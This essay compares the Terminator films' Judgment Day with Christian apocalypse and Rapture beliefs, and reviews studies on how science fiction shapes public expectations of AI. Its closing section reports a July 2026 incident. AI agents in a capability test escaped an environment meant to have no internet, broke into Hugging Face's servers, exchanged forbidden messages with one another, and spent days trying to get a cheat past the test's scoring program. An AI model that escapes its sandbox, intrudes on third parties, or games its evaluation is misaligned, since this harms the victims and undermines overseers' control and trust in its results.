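# Judgment Day and the "Rapture for nerds": the Terminator films, AI catastrophe and the comparison with religion

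## The films, the Singularity and the Christian end times

In the *Terminator* films, Judgment Day is the day a military computer network, Skynet, starts a nuclear war against humanity. "The Rapture for nerds" is a mocking name, usually linked with the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, for the belief that machines cleverer than people will soon arrive and remake the world. Both phrases come from Christian teaching about the end of history, and both often come up in arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Journalists and officials invoke Judgment Day when a machine does something alarming. In July 2026, after an OpenAI system broke into another company's servers, the day acquired the nickname "Skynet Day", as the Associated Press reporters Kellman and Bahr (2026) noted in *James Cameron tried to warn us*. Critics talk of the Rapture when they suspect that someone who talks about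 superhuman AI has just found a new religion.

### Two films and a date

Most of *The Terminator* (1984), which James Cameron directed and co-wrote, takes place over a few days in Los Angeles in 1984. Two figures arrive naked from 2029 in a burst of electricity. One of them, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, is a Terminator, a metal skeleton under living tissue, and it starts killing the Sarah Connors in the phone book one by one. The other is a human soldier, Kyle Reese. He reaches the right Sarah Connor, a waitress, in time to save her, and explains what is going on.

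A company called Cyberdyne Systems will build a computer network, Skynet, for the defence of the United States. Skynet will become intelligent and launch a nuclear war. Its machines will then round up the survivors into extermination camps, until John Connor starts a resistance. By 2029 the resistance is about to win, and Skynet, as a last resort, sends a Terminator back in time to kill John's mother, Sarah, before she can have him.

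Reese and Sarah fall in love on the run, and Reese turns out to be John's father. He dies in a factory, blowing the Terminator in half, and Sarah crushes what is left of it in a hydraulic press. The film ends with the war still coming and Sarah, pregnant, driving through Mexico towards a storm and recording tapes for her son.

Cameron's sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), cost about fifteen times as much as the first film and has a much more exact timetable. As Kellman and Bahr recount it, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, and humans no longer make decisions in strategic defence. The network learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. When its makers try to shut it down, Skynet attacks Russia so that the Russian counterstrike will fall on the United States. Three billion people die, roughly half the world's population at the time.

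The film takes place two years before that date. Sarah is in a mental hospital because of her violent attempts to stop a war that nobody else believes in, and John is a boy in foster care. Skynet sends a newer Terminator, the T-1000, to kill him. It is made of liquid metal and can take on anyone's shape. The future John sends back a reprogrammed Terminator of the older Schwarzenegger model to guard his younger self. John and this Terminator get Sarah out of the hospital. She learns that a Cyberdyne engineer, Miles Dyson, is developing the microprocessor that will make Skynet possible, and she goes to his house to shoot him, but can't do it.

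When Dyson hears what his work will lead to, he agrees to help destroy it. He reveals that he has been copying the processor of the Terminator that Sarah crushed in 1984, which means that Skynet derives from the machine it sent to kill her. Dyson dies as the group blows up the laboratory, and the T-1000 is destroyed in a vat of molten steel. The friendly Terminator has to go into the vat too, because the chip in its head could be used to create Skynet again. The film ends with Sarah driving down a highway, not knowing what the future holds.

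Cameron intended that to be the end. But a *Terminator* film needs a Judgment Day, so the sequels introduced new ones. In *Terminator 3* (2003), it moves to 2004 and happens. John and his future wife think they are on their way to prevent it, but find themselves in a bunker built for surviving it. *Terminator Salvation* (2009) shows the war itself, in 2018. *Terminator Genisys* (2015) moves the launch to 2017. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), which ignores the previous three films, Sarah did stop Skynet, but people later build a different military AI, Legion, which destroys civilisation.

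### Where Skynet came from

Cameron's starting point was a dream he had in Rome in 1982, while ill with a fever, of a metal torso with kitchen knives dragging itself out of an explosion. The dream did not include a computer network, but stories about machines turning on people were already common. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and wipe out humanity. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), turns on its crew. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes control of the world by threatening to use the missiles. In *Terminator vs. Terminator*, Brians (1995) found the debt to *Colossus* the most striking, ahead of the debt to the writer Harlan Ellison, who threatened to sue and got Cameron to acknowledge some borrowing. Brians,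 a scholar of nuclear-war fiction, also saw Skynet as a version of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, and traced the films' term "hunter-killer" to it. Kellman and Bahr doubt that Cameron was sounding a warning at all. They are probably right about AI in 1984 but wrong about nuclear war, at least for the second film. Cameron said in an interview at the time that he wanted to get people thinking about nuclear war, with the action as a sugar coating. Brians thought the message was muddled, because a computer that starts the war by itself absolves the politicians and the voters who elected them.

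### Four terms from the AI debate

Skynet's few weeks of "geometric" learning are a compressed version of an idea that people take seriously outside the cinema, the Singularity. This is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence changes the world too fast to predict. In the usual argument for it, people build a machine that is as good as they are at designing such machines. That machine designs a better one faster than people could have, and the better one does the same. If nothing slows the process down, which is not certain, a fairly small number of rounds leads to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task.

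*The Terminator*, Reason magazine's short review of the first film, says Skynet "embodies the dreaded Singularity", the point at which technology moves beyond human control. Many others who write about the Singularity look forward to it, and expect superintelligent machines to cure disease, and perhaps ageing and death as well. MacLeod's joke makes sense only if the word has this hopeful meaning.

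Much of the disagreement between the hopeful and the fearful concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Skynet is a crude example of failure, since its makers wanted it to defend the United States and it attacked humanity instead. People who worry that something similar could really happen often speak of existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The missile attack of August 1997 would not meet this definition by itself, because about half of humanity survives and might eventually rebuild, but a victory for the machines in the war that follows would.

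### The biblical pattern

The subtitle of the second film, *Judgment Day*, comes from the Last Judgment, the Christian belief that at the end of history God will judge everyone, living and dead, rewarding the faithful and punishing the wicked. The best-known account is in the Book of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, which was written around the end of the first century and is probably, among other things, a disguised attack on the Roman Empire. Its Greek title, *Apokalypsis*, means "unveiling". Scholars use the word apocalypticism for the belief that the present world will soon end in a decisive event, often with a better world to follow.

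In Walliss and Quinby's *Reel Revelations* (2010), a collection of essays on apocalypse in film, the religion scholar Jon Stone insists that an apocalypse must include an unveiling. In an ancient apocalypse, a human being receives a message from another world, for example through an angel or on a journey to heaven. Large-scale destruction is not enough, so Stone excludes *Dr. Strangelove*, although the world ends in it. He includes *The Terminator* because Reese brings his warning from a place that nobody in 1984 can see. Stone finds that many films of this sort share a plot in which somebody receives a warning from outside, the authorities refuse to listen, and the hero saves society with a few ragged companions. Sarah Connor fits this plot very well when she tries to tell a psychiatrist about 29 August 1997.

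Other borrowings are more obvious. A messenger tells an ordinary young woman that she will bear the deliverer of humanity, as the angel Gabriel tells Mary in Luke's Gospel. The enemy hunts the child and kills other people who are in the way, which Christianity Today (2009) compares to the slaughter of the innocents, King Herod's massacre of the infants of Bethlehem. The child, John Connor, has the same initials as Jesus Christ. The people who live through the catastrophe are like the Bible's "remnant", the few survivors with whom God begins again, and Stone describes John and his future wife in their bunker as a new Adam and Eve.

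Greg Garrett, a professor of English who also writes in the Walliss and Quinby volume, adds that John Connor repeatedly goes down into tombs and comes out again. In the second film the tomb is an underground weapons cache. In the third John hides in a coffin and escapes in a hearse. In the fourth he goes down into Skynet's base and frees the prisoners, which Garrett reads as the Harrowing of Hell, the old belief that Christ went down among the dead before his resurrection and released them.

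It is hard to say how much of this Cameron intended. Christianity Today points out that the initials are also James Cameron's, so they may be only a signature. Reese is an odd match for Gabriel, because he fathers the child. The exact date is also less biblical than it looks. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus tells his disciples that nobody knows the day or the hour, although Christian interpreters have named dates anyway. And nobody separates the good from the bad on the films' Judgment Day, when the missiles kill both.

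A deliverer whose coming people know about in advance does carry over to the films. Garrett draws on a distinction in Jewish thought about the Messiah. Some expected a king who would restore the old kingdom of David, and others expected one who would bring in a new and perfect world after this one was destroyed. Garrett argues that John Connor has a bit of both, because he fights to put humans back in charge but also befriends a machine, which suggests that humans and machines might some day live together. Garrett suspected that a later film would have Connor sacrifice his life to save the world. Instead, Skynet turns him into a machine in *Genisys*, and a Terminator shoots him dead as a boy at the start of *Dark Fate*.

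### Prophecy and "no fate"

All this prophecy is hard to reconcile with the series' best-known slogan, "no fate but what we make". In *Terminator 2* Sarah carves the first two words into a table before she sets off to kill Dyson. People, including Garrett, often attribute the line to both of Cameron's films, but Overthinking It's *No Fate But What We Make* (2009) points out that nobody speaks it in the first one. It was in the script but was dropped during production or editing, leaving only Reese's message from John that "the future is not set".

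Even that shorter line is hard to reconcile with the plot of the first film, in which every attempt to change history helps to bring it about. Skynet sends a killer to prevent John's birth, so John sends Reese, and John is born as a result. In scenes that Cameron cut, Sarah and Reese decide to sabotage Cyberdyne before it can create Skynet. According to a post at Christianity Today, their plan draws the Terminator to the Cyberdyne factory, where it leaves behind the parts from which the company will build Skynet.

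Brians had a political objection to this fatalism. He saw the first film in 1984, in the middle of an arms race, with a young audience that cheered for the Terminator. He considered it a survivalist fantasy in which nuclear war is inevitable and the sensible response is to learn to shoot. He thought that treating the war as inevitable was a way to stop thinking about it, much as people stop thinking about their own deaths. He liked the second film much better because its heroes try to stop the war, although this makes the plot contradict itself. If they succeed, there is no war, so nobody sends Reese back and John is never born. Brians did not mind this much, since nearly every time-travel story depends on ignoring its own logic.

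Scholars of religion tend to see the slogan as the point where Hollywood departs from the Bible. According to E-International Relations' *Contemporary Apocalyptic Cinema*, the end in Revelation is supernatural and essentially unavoidable, whereas in the apocalyptic films of the 1990s it is a problem that people can solve with courage, ingenuity and some help from science. Stone notices the same difference and attributes it to American optimism. He adds that the films, unlike the ancient texts, usually make the messenger or the recipient of the message the rescuer as well.

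The third film doesn't fit this contrast. Garrett reads its ending as a return to destiny, because John learns that there was never any chance of preventing Judgment Day. Many Americans, Garrett remarks, believe the same about the real one. The series has therefore presented the future both as fixed and as open to change. The Immanent Frame's *Christ and the Terminator* (2008) quotes a New York Times critic, Ginia Bellafante, who found both ideas in the television spin-off *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*. She observed that the show nods to "the humanistic notion that it is in man's power to change fate" and then brings in a Christ figure to do the changing. This seems about right for the films as well, in which the future can be changed, but mostly by the Connors.

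### The Rapture

The Rapture is a much newer part of Christian tradition than the Last Judgment. Some Protestants, especially American evangelicals, believe that Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven before the final disasters begin. The belief is based on Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which he writes that when the Lord descends from heaven the dead in Christ will rise, and believers who are still alive will be "caught up together with them in the clouds". For most of Christian history, readers took this as part of Christ's one return at the end. The idea of a separate, earlier removal of the faithful owes its modern form to John Nelson Darby (1800–1882), a preacher and early leader of a small Protestant movement, the Plymouth Brethren. He popularised it from the 1830s. Some people claim there were earlier versions, including one from around 1300, but the evidence for that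 one is an anonymous text and is not very solid.

John Walliss sets out Darby's system in his own chapter of the Walliss and Quinby book. History consists of seven ages, or dispensations. In each of them God tests humanity, humanity fails, and a catastrophe follows; the first age, for instance, ended with the expulsion from Eden. We live in the sixth. The seventh will be the thousand-year reign of Christ on earth, and in between comes a fixed series of events:

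1. Jesus takes the true believers up to heaven. This is the Rapture.
2. Everyone else endures seven years of Tribulation, under a world ruler known as the Beast or the Antichrist and under the wrath of God.
3. Christ returns with the believers, wins the battle of Armageddon and shuts Satan away for the thousand years.

In Darby's scheme, the Last Judgment comes after the thousand years are over. That puts it more than a millennium after the Rapture, though people loosely use "Rapture" and "Judgment Day" as two names for the end of the world.

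Darby's ideas reached a large American public through the Scofield Reference Bible of 1909, and a much larger one through Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth*, a bestseller of the 1970s. Lindsey read Revelation as a forecast of modern war. He took the fire and brimstone to be nuclear weapons, the sores on the wicked to be radiation sickness, and the locusts with the sting of scorpions to be attack helicopters. So by the time Cameron began writing, many Americans already had a biblical picture of nuclear doomsday. Churches and youth camps also showed *A Thief in the Night* (1972), a film about those who miss the Rapture, to an audience its producer estimated at some 300 million. The *Left Behind* novels, a series of thrillers that began in 1995, took the same story into the mainstream.

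In those novels, a group called the Tribulation Force, made up of people who converted too late for the Rapture, fights the Antichrist. John Connor's resistance is in much the same position, and this is about as close as the two stories come. The *Terminator* films, though, have a Tribulation and no Rapture. Nobody goes up to heaven beforehand, so everyone alive on 29 August 1997 is at risk.

Judgment Day is therefore a story of destruction, which people ought to prevent if they can and survive if they can't, while the Rapture is a story of rescue. Many people who grew up with the Rapture remember a childhood fear of being left behind. But a believer can look forward to it, as nobody in the films looks forward to Judgment Day, and does not have to fight anyone to bring it about. The two comparisons are therefore different criticisms of people who talk about superintelligence. Critics who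 say "Skynet" are accusing them of being afraid of a film monster, while critics who say "the Rapture" are accusing them of wishful thinking, of wanting something to come down from the sky and save them.

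## What studies show about science fiction and public expectations

Calling someone's fear of AI a fear of Skynet only makes sense if films can cause such fears, and many people assume they can. In *The New York Times*, the American academic Ed Finn warned that stories about killer robots are a dangerous way to think about AI, because they influence decisions about how real systems should operate. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young replied on Good Authority, a site where academics write about politics, that there had been very little research on this. They had just done some, and found that the influence of such stories was more complicated than Finn suggested.

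A film could change what people can picture when they think about the future, what they think will probably happen, or what they want governments and companies to do. It could easily have one of these effects without the others. For example, a person may find Skynet the easiest AI disaster to imagine, consider it practically impossible, and still want to ban autonomous weapons because of a news report about drones.

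### How a film could change someone's mind

Researchers in this area mostly rely on two theories. The first is cultivation theory, which the communication scholar George Gerbner developed from the 1970s. It holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to think the world is like the patterns they repeatedly see there. In the standard example, heavy viewers see so many murders on screen that they overestimate the danger in their own streets. Gerbner was interested in television as a whole, but later researchers have applied the idea to single genres. On this theory, watching *The Terminator* once matters little compared with also regularly seeing HAL 9000, the machines of *The Matrix* and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film, and seldom seeing a computer that works as intended.

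Narrative transportation, by contrast, can happen in a single sitting. It means becoming so absorbed in a story that one loses track of one's surroundings. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that the more absorbed people were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story afterwards. A likely reason is that someone worrying about whether Sarah Connor will get out of the factory isn't questioning the film's premise.

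Neither theory implies that science fiction makes people afraid of AI, since the effect depends on what the films show. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that the studies behind the common impression that menacing machines outnumber friendly ones did not include a systematic count. The friendly ones include Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, and the Schwarzenegger model in *Terminator 2*, who protects a child.

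The simplest way to test either theory is to ask people how much science fiction they watch and what they think of AI. If the keenest viewers are also the most worried, the films may have worried them, or worried people may like watching such films. Something else, such as age or an interest in technology, may also explain both the viewing and the worry. Researchers can adjust only for the other factors they have measured, and the adjustment doesn't show whether the films cause the worry or the worry leads people to the films. Interviewing the same people twice helps somewhat with that second problem.

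An experiment avoids these problems because researchers randomly choose who sees the picture or clip. If the groups then differ by more than luck would explain, seeing it is responsible. But experiments are short, and the films are everywhere. Researchers can't assign half of a sample to grow up without *The Terminator*, and most people in a control group already know roughly what a metal skeleton with red eyes stands for. An experiment can show that a little more exposure makes no difference, but it can't measure the effect of forty years of it.

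### What people can picture

The most detailed evidence on imagination comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026). The researchers interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They wanted people without expert knowledge, so they excluded science and engineering students and anyone working in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

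The students described the best and worst long-term futures with AI and robots that they could imagine, whether or not they thought them likely. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they expected to happen. This separation is the study's main strength, because most research on the subject doesn't distinguish the futures people can imagine from the ones they expect.

When the students had to imagine a very bad future, many of them thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third used a film or series as shorthand for what they had in mind. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Another described people running away from robots while everything burned, then said that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said that it had not influenced them.

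Participants found good futures much harder to imagine. They usually hoped only for better hospitals and schools, or for robots that would cook and wash up. One took the robot vacuum cleaner as a model for society as a whole. Vicsek and Pinter found only a few references to fiction with anything good in it, namely *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Even these are not very encouraging. In *Elysium* the rich keep advanced machines for themselves on a space station, and in *Her* a man falls in love with his operating system, which then leaves him.

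Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They mean that people can picture bad technological futures, and tell stories about them, much more easily than good ones, because their culture supplies so many ready-made bad ones. The gap also shows in how far ahead the students looked, since their utopias were more or less the present with better appliances, while their disasters lay a century or two away and overturned the whole of society.

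It is less clear that science fiction is the cause. More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to talk about, and one gave a reason that has little to do with AI: a world where everyone is happy has less potential for drama. If that is right, people might find good futures hard to describe even if Hollywood had never made a film about robots. Testing this would require comparing the students with people who grew up on cheerful stories about AI, who would be hard to find. But the films evidently do supply the details. The students specifically described a machine uprising, although most of them didn't like science fiction and one said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

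That remark also raises a problem for surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers. If people pick up the plot from jokes and conversation, non-viewers have been exposed to it too, and a real effect of the films might not appear in the comparison.

We can't tell from sixty students in one city how common any of this is, and Vicsek and Pinter don't claim otherwise. In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked a much larger, representative sample of 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. Robots were by far the most common answer, with 554 mentions. Science fiction of any kind was mentioned by 203 people, or 11%, and the Terminator or Skynet by only 35, fewer than 2%. Many answers were a single word, so some people who said "robots" may have been picturing the Terminator. Still, people seem to bring up *The Terminator* when they want an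 example of AI going wrong, not whenever they hear of AI.

Vicsek and Pinter think the gap matters politically, because people can hardly work towards a future they can't describe. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This may well be worthwhile, but the interviews are not evidence for it, because nobody measured whether students with richer utopias were more active or had better ideas about policy. They also worry that dramatic, remote dangers draw attention away from nearer ones such as biased algorithms. Other researchers have tested by experiment whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms.

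### What people think likely

Most of the Budapest students did not expect a robot uprising. They thought that films exaggerate because films need conflict, and the future they considered achievable was a modest one in which robots help around the house. They should have expected an uprising if vividness were enough to make a future seem likely, or if they had followed good-story bias, the tendency to judge a future likely because it makes a satisfying story.

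Still, only six of the 60 called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. The typical view was that it has some truth in it, "terribly amplified", as one student put it. Many said something like the films might happen in 100 or 200 years, which let them take the danger seriously without having to act on it. A few said the films were so gloomy that they had made them think better of AI.

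The second group of students, who had used ChatGPT and similar programs, relied less on films and more on their own experience. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some felt their experience showed that the films exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a program could already talk this well.

In the best-known survey on the question, *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) questioned 1,222 people in the United States in the spring of 2020. The sample matched the census for age, education and gender. Respondents ticked as many items as they liked on a list of things that AI might be able to do. 228 of them (19%) ticked "Take over the world", and 624 (51%) ticked "Replace human jobs". Optimists about the future of AI outnumbered pessimists by 49% to 20%.

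*The Terminator* does not seem to dominate these respondents' views of AI. Nader and colleagues also asked about 15 films, series and games by name, and the *Terminator* films had the worst reputation, with 35% of respondents considering their portrayal of AI negative and only 16% positive. But 35% also found that portrayal realistic, while 49% found it unrealistic. For *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology in the near future, 57% found the portrayal realistic.

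Nader and colleagues found no significant relationship between learning about AI from entertainment and expecting a takeover. This is weak evidence against films having a strong effect on that expectation, since most people had several sources of information and may not remember where they got an idea.

They did report a relationship with realism. By their account, people who think entertainment media depict AI realistically are 1.3 times more likely to believe that it can take over the world, with a p-value of .005. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there is really no difference between the groups, so .005 would be strong evidence. The counts they print are as follows:

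| | Media depict AI realistically | Media do not |
|---|---|---|
| Believes AI could take over the world | 108 | 33 |
| Does not believe it | 347 | 142 |

The figure of 1.3 is an odds ratio. Among people who found the portrayals realistic, the odds of believing in a takeover were 108 to 347, or about 0.31. Among those who did not, they were 33 to 142, or about 0.23. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1.34, and so does working across the rows of the table:

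(108/33) / (347/142) = 1.34

An odds ratio isn't quite the same as "times more likely". Of the first group, 23.7% believed in a takeover, compared with 18.9% of the second, so the first group was about 1.25 times as likely to believe in one. The difference between the two measures is small here, but it can be large. Nader and colleagues also report that people who find the portrayals realistic are nearly four times more likely to think they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI, but the percentages are 42% and 15%, a ratio of 2.8.

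The p-value is a bigger problem, because it does not fit the counts. Nader and colleagues say they used the chi-square test, the usual one for a table like this, which compares the four counts with those expected if the two beliefs were unrelated. For these counts, the result is a chi-square of 1.73 and a p-value of about 0.19, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9, meaning slightly less belief in a takeover, to about 2.1. The same test gives clearly significant results for the other four comparisons in their table, so the error seems limited to this one. It may be a misprint in the counts or in the p-value. As printed, the counts do not support a link between belief in films and belief in a takeover, though this comparison is the study's main evidence for one.

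Even if the relationship is real, it would not show that films cause the belief. Someone who already thinks AI could take over the world will naturally find a film about it more realistic. The other comparisons don't suggest that people who trust the films are frightened. Among those who took a side on the future of AI, 83% of people who found the portrayals realistic were optimists, compared with 64% of people who did not. The people who found the portrayals realistic were also less likely to say that AI could take jobs or carry out surveillance. Nader and colleagues suspect this is because people hear about jobs and surveillance from the news and about robot lovers and robot armies from films, but they say the idea needs more research.

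Brewer and colleagues asked people for their first thoughts about AI. Some danger was mentioned by 13% and some benefit by 9%, although news stories of the time stressed benefits more often than dangers. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely than others to mention dangers, but they were more likely to mention science fiction. (The article gives an odds ratio of 10.02 for mentioning science fiction, but the coefficient printed next to it corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.32.) Only 56 people in the sample, about 3%, mentioned the end of the world or a takeover by machines.

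Such numbers depend heavily on the question. A takeover is the first thought of 3% of Americans, but 19% select it from a list. People are even more pessimistic when asked about more advanced machines. Nader and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang in which Americans estimated a 54% chance that machines would outperform the typical human at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten years, and expected these machines to do more harm than good. None of these figures measures how many people expect human extinction or Judgment Day.

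The studies are also getting old. The American answers date from 2020 or earlier, and the last of the Budapest interviews took place in February 2025, well over a year before the break-in nicknamed "Skynet Day". If people have become more worried since July 2026, the break-in itself is the first explanation to consider, before the films. The nickname makes the two influences harder to separate, because news of the event came with a reference to the film.

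### What people want done

Carpenter and Young's experiment was about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to frighten the public. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that the label made no difference to people's opinions, and she concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people.

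A study published in 2018 surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. All of them said which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that they would have science fiction in mind when they gave their opinions, and half answered it afterwards. Good Authority reports that neither the order of the questions nor the
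phrase "killer robots" made a significant difference to opinions in the sample as a whole.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Asking about the films first increased opposition, but only among the most devoted fans. Unlike the correlation with viewing, the effect of question order is experimental evidence. It suggests that the films give some people a reason to oppose the weapons, which a reminder can bring to mind. But an effect found in one subgroup, after the main comparisons have shown none, often fails to replicate. Carpenter and Young concluded that most opposition comes from worries about the weapons themselves. When people explained their views in their own words, they gave a variety of moral and tactical objections, and few mentioned science fiction.

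Opinions on autonomous weapons can change. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 article, notes that in American experiments support depends on the context, and that many of the scenarios involve terrorist targets, which may raise approval. The target seems to affect support more than the name people use for the weapon.

A second experiment, reported by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used pictures of Skynet itself. It was part of the same March 2020 American survey that asked for first thoughts about AI. The researchers randomly assigned people to 16 groups, which combined four texts with four picture conditions. Everyone read a neutral definition of AI, either alone or with a sentence about how AI could improve lives, a sentence about how it "could spell the end of humanity", or both. They saw either no pictures,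 a smart speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly household robots, or the Skynet logo and a Terminator together with Ultron. Afterwards people said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

The pictures had no effect by themselves, and the texts had a small one. People who read the hopeful sentence scored 2.59 on average, and those who read the frightening one scored 2.41. Those who read neither scored 2.50, which did not differ significantly from either group. Pictures and texts together had a slightly larger effect. The average was lowest, at 2.22, for people who got the frightening sentence with the pictures of Skynet and Ultron, and highest, at 2.70, for those who got the hopeful sentence with the pictures of Siri and the speaker.

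The half-point gap is between the most extreme of 16 groups, so some of it is probably luck. Even the group with the lowest score was slightly on the favourable side of the middle of the scale. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people need a text to know what to make of a picture. This fits the Budapest interviews quite well, since the students there used the Terminator to illustrate a point rather than to prove one. It also suggests that when a newspaper prints a Terminator next to an article, the article influences readers more than the picture does. The experiment measured opinions only once, directly after a glance at the pictures, so nobody knows whether even this small effect lasted until the next day.

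The University of Delaware's *Artificial intelligence* (2020), a press article on the same March 2020 survey, reports that 67% of Americans who often watch science fiction wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of those who don't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. The simplest version of the Skynet theory predicts the opposite.

When Brewer and colleagues controlled for sex, education, income, politics, trust in scientific authority, following technology news and several other factors, watching *The Terminator* no longer predicted support for AI in either direction. The 12-point difference most likely arose because science fiction appeals to people who already like technology, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the film makes people like AI.

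They also went back to 1,205 of the same people in September and October 2020 to see whose opinions had changed. Overall, watching science fiction did not predict any change, but it did in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news closely, regular viewers ended up more favourable to AI (2.89 on the same scale from 0 to 4) than non-viewers (2.30). Among science fiction fans, those who often talked about technology with friends and family ended up less favourable (1.77) than those who never did (2.65).

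Brewer and colleagues had predicted the result for news because they expected mostly positive reporting to help viewers see the menacing films as exaggerated. They explained the result for conversation only afterwards, suggesting that frightening films may be more fun to talk about. These combinations added less than one percentage point to the share of differences in opinion that their model explained, so they deserve little weight.

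Viewers may also be hopeful and worried about AI at the same time. For *Artists or art thieves?* (2024), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues surveyed 1,035 Americans in December 2022 about programs that generate images. Frequent science fiction viewers supported AI art more than people who seldom or never watched the genre, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They were also more convinced, by about 0.2 points, that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. A single question about whether someone is for or against AI would not capture this mix of views. The mix may also help to explain why keen viewers are more hostile than others to autonomous weapons but not to AI in general. A viewer of *Terminator 2* could reasonably want more AI and still oppose arming it.

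There is better evidence that fiction can change other political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reported three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the stories did not make people trust the government less or feel more powerless. The experiments were about dystopian fiction in general, so they don't show that *The Terminator* makes anyone want to blow up a laboratory, as Sarah Connor does. But they are evidence that stories can affect how people think about real politics. They also suggest that researchers who only ask whether people support AI may be looking for the wrong effect.

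Almost all of this evidence is American, but *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) draws on a survey the team commissioned in France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. It tested whether four stories about military AI that are common in English-language fiction mean anything to people elsewhere. In the two hopeful stories, AI gives us better weapons or becomes a companion and guardian. In the two fearful ones, it rises up against its makers or blurs the line between humans and machines. The survey found that people in all four countries shared these stories, with some variation, and that there were also distinct local ones, especially in India and Japan. People were unsure and knew little about military AI, but they leaned towards a negative view of it and mostly wanted regulation.

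The same stories turn up in Tokyo and Paris. This may reflect Hollywood's reach, or people who think about armed machines may arrive at the same few fears independently. Bode and colleagues say they did not design their study to establish causes, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Films may matter more through their influence on politicians and journalists than through public opinion. Carpenter thought the term "killer robots" affected media coverage of the campaign for a ban, even though it did not sway the public. Nader and colleagues describe how the New York police acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020. The machines reminded many residents of an episode of *Black Mirror* in which very similar ones hunt people down. City council members made the same comparison when they denounced the decision, and the contract was cancelled in April 2021. They may have had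 other objections and used the episode because everyone would understand it. An opinion survey would not have detected this kind of influence, which requires only a few people in the right positions and an audience that recognises the reference.

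## The Terminator in news reports, defence policy and AI laboratories

Journalists, generals and AI researchers have more influence over AI than the average filmgoer, and all three groups bring up *The Terminator*. The researchers also face a stranger problem because the systems they build were trained on text that includes summaries of its plot.

### Skynet Day

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without supervision, in an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards against hacking to see the most the models could do. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and explained that the agents were looking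 for the answers to the test.

The next day, when the headlines appeared, became known as "Skynet Day", but the break-in had begun by 11 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. In *Terminator 2* Skynet becomes self-aware at an exact minute, but the real events had no such moment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces them back to 12 May, when one agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Later that month an internal team noticed some of the forbidden messages and internet access. In early July the agents caused an outage. The security team repaired the damage without realising what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. The nickname leaves out these missed chances, which are probably the most useful part of the story for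 anyone who runs such tests.

The comparison with Skynet also suggests the wrong motive. Skynet attacks humanity because its makers try to shut it down, whereas OpenAI's models were "hyperfocused" on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the right answer through an earlier shortcut, but some had read that the test would also check how they found it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain the extra check, so this effort gained them no points.

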